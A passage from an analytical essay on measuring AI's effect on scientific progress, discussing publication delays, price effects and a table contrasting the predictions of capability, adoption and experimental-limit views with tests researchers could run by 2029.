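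Delay can make a capability gain look like slow adoption. If a typical project takes 18 months and publication takes another six, the average paper published in December 2026 began in December 2024, so it provides hardly any evidence about the models of 2026. Other records have shorter delays, such as Microsoft's security flaws, which are dated by disclosure rather than discovery. Researchers could reduce the problem by counting earlier events, such as preprints or data deposits.

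Falling prices can make an adoption gain look like a capability gain. Suppose an analysis is worth $5 to a laboratory, and the old model costs $10 per analysis while an equally good new one costs $1. The laboratory starts using AI soon after the new model's release, although capability hasn't changed. Better software can have the same effect by reducing the number of tokens a model needs. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Kimi K3 needed 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another. A study could separate price from capability by giving some laboratories the old model for free.

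### What each view predicts

The three views lead to different predictions for the next few years. The predictions in the table follow from the definitions of the three limits, and the people who hold the views may not have endorsed them.

| What to check by the end of 2029 | Capability limit | Adoption limit | Experimental limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories that get a stronger model and change nothing else | More findings soon afterwards | Little change | More analyses, but no more findings |
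| The models of 2026 with the tools of 2029 | Little better than in 2026 | Close to the results of newer models | More hypotheses, but no more findings |
| Similar laboratories with the same model | Similar gains | Very different gains, depending on workflow | Differences that follow equipment, staff and approval times |
| Fields that speed up most | Those where models have improved most | Those that have trained people and changed their procedures | Those with quick tests or more laboratory capacity |

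The capability view would be hard to defend if models became much stronger by 2029 but fields that need little equipment, such as statistics and theoretical physics, produced results no faster. If the view is right, each model's gains should also come early and then run out. Researchers could test this by keeping one model available for two years and counting the discoveries people make with it in each half-year.

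On the adoption view, the same count should keep rising as people learn to use the model. Laboratories that reorganise their work around a 2026 model should still be improving in 2028, even if they never upgrade. The trial with economists also tests this view. The group with the research suite should submit and publish more than the group with a general-purpose AI. If both groups do equally well, this kind of workflow doesn't help, although another might.

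The experimental view predicts that mathematics and software will stay well ahead of laboratory biology, and that the time from grant to first result in a mouse study will hardly change. It also predicts that a funder who cuts a 12-month decision to four weeks will speed up projects more than one who pays for better AI. The view would be wrong about a field whose laboratories doubled their rate of findings with the same staff, equipment and approval times, which could happen if models chose experiments so well that each finding needed only half as many.
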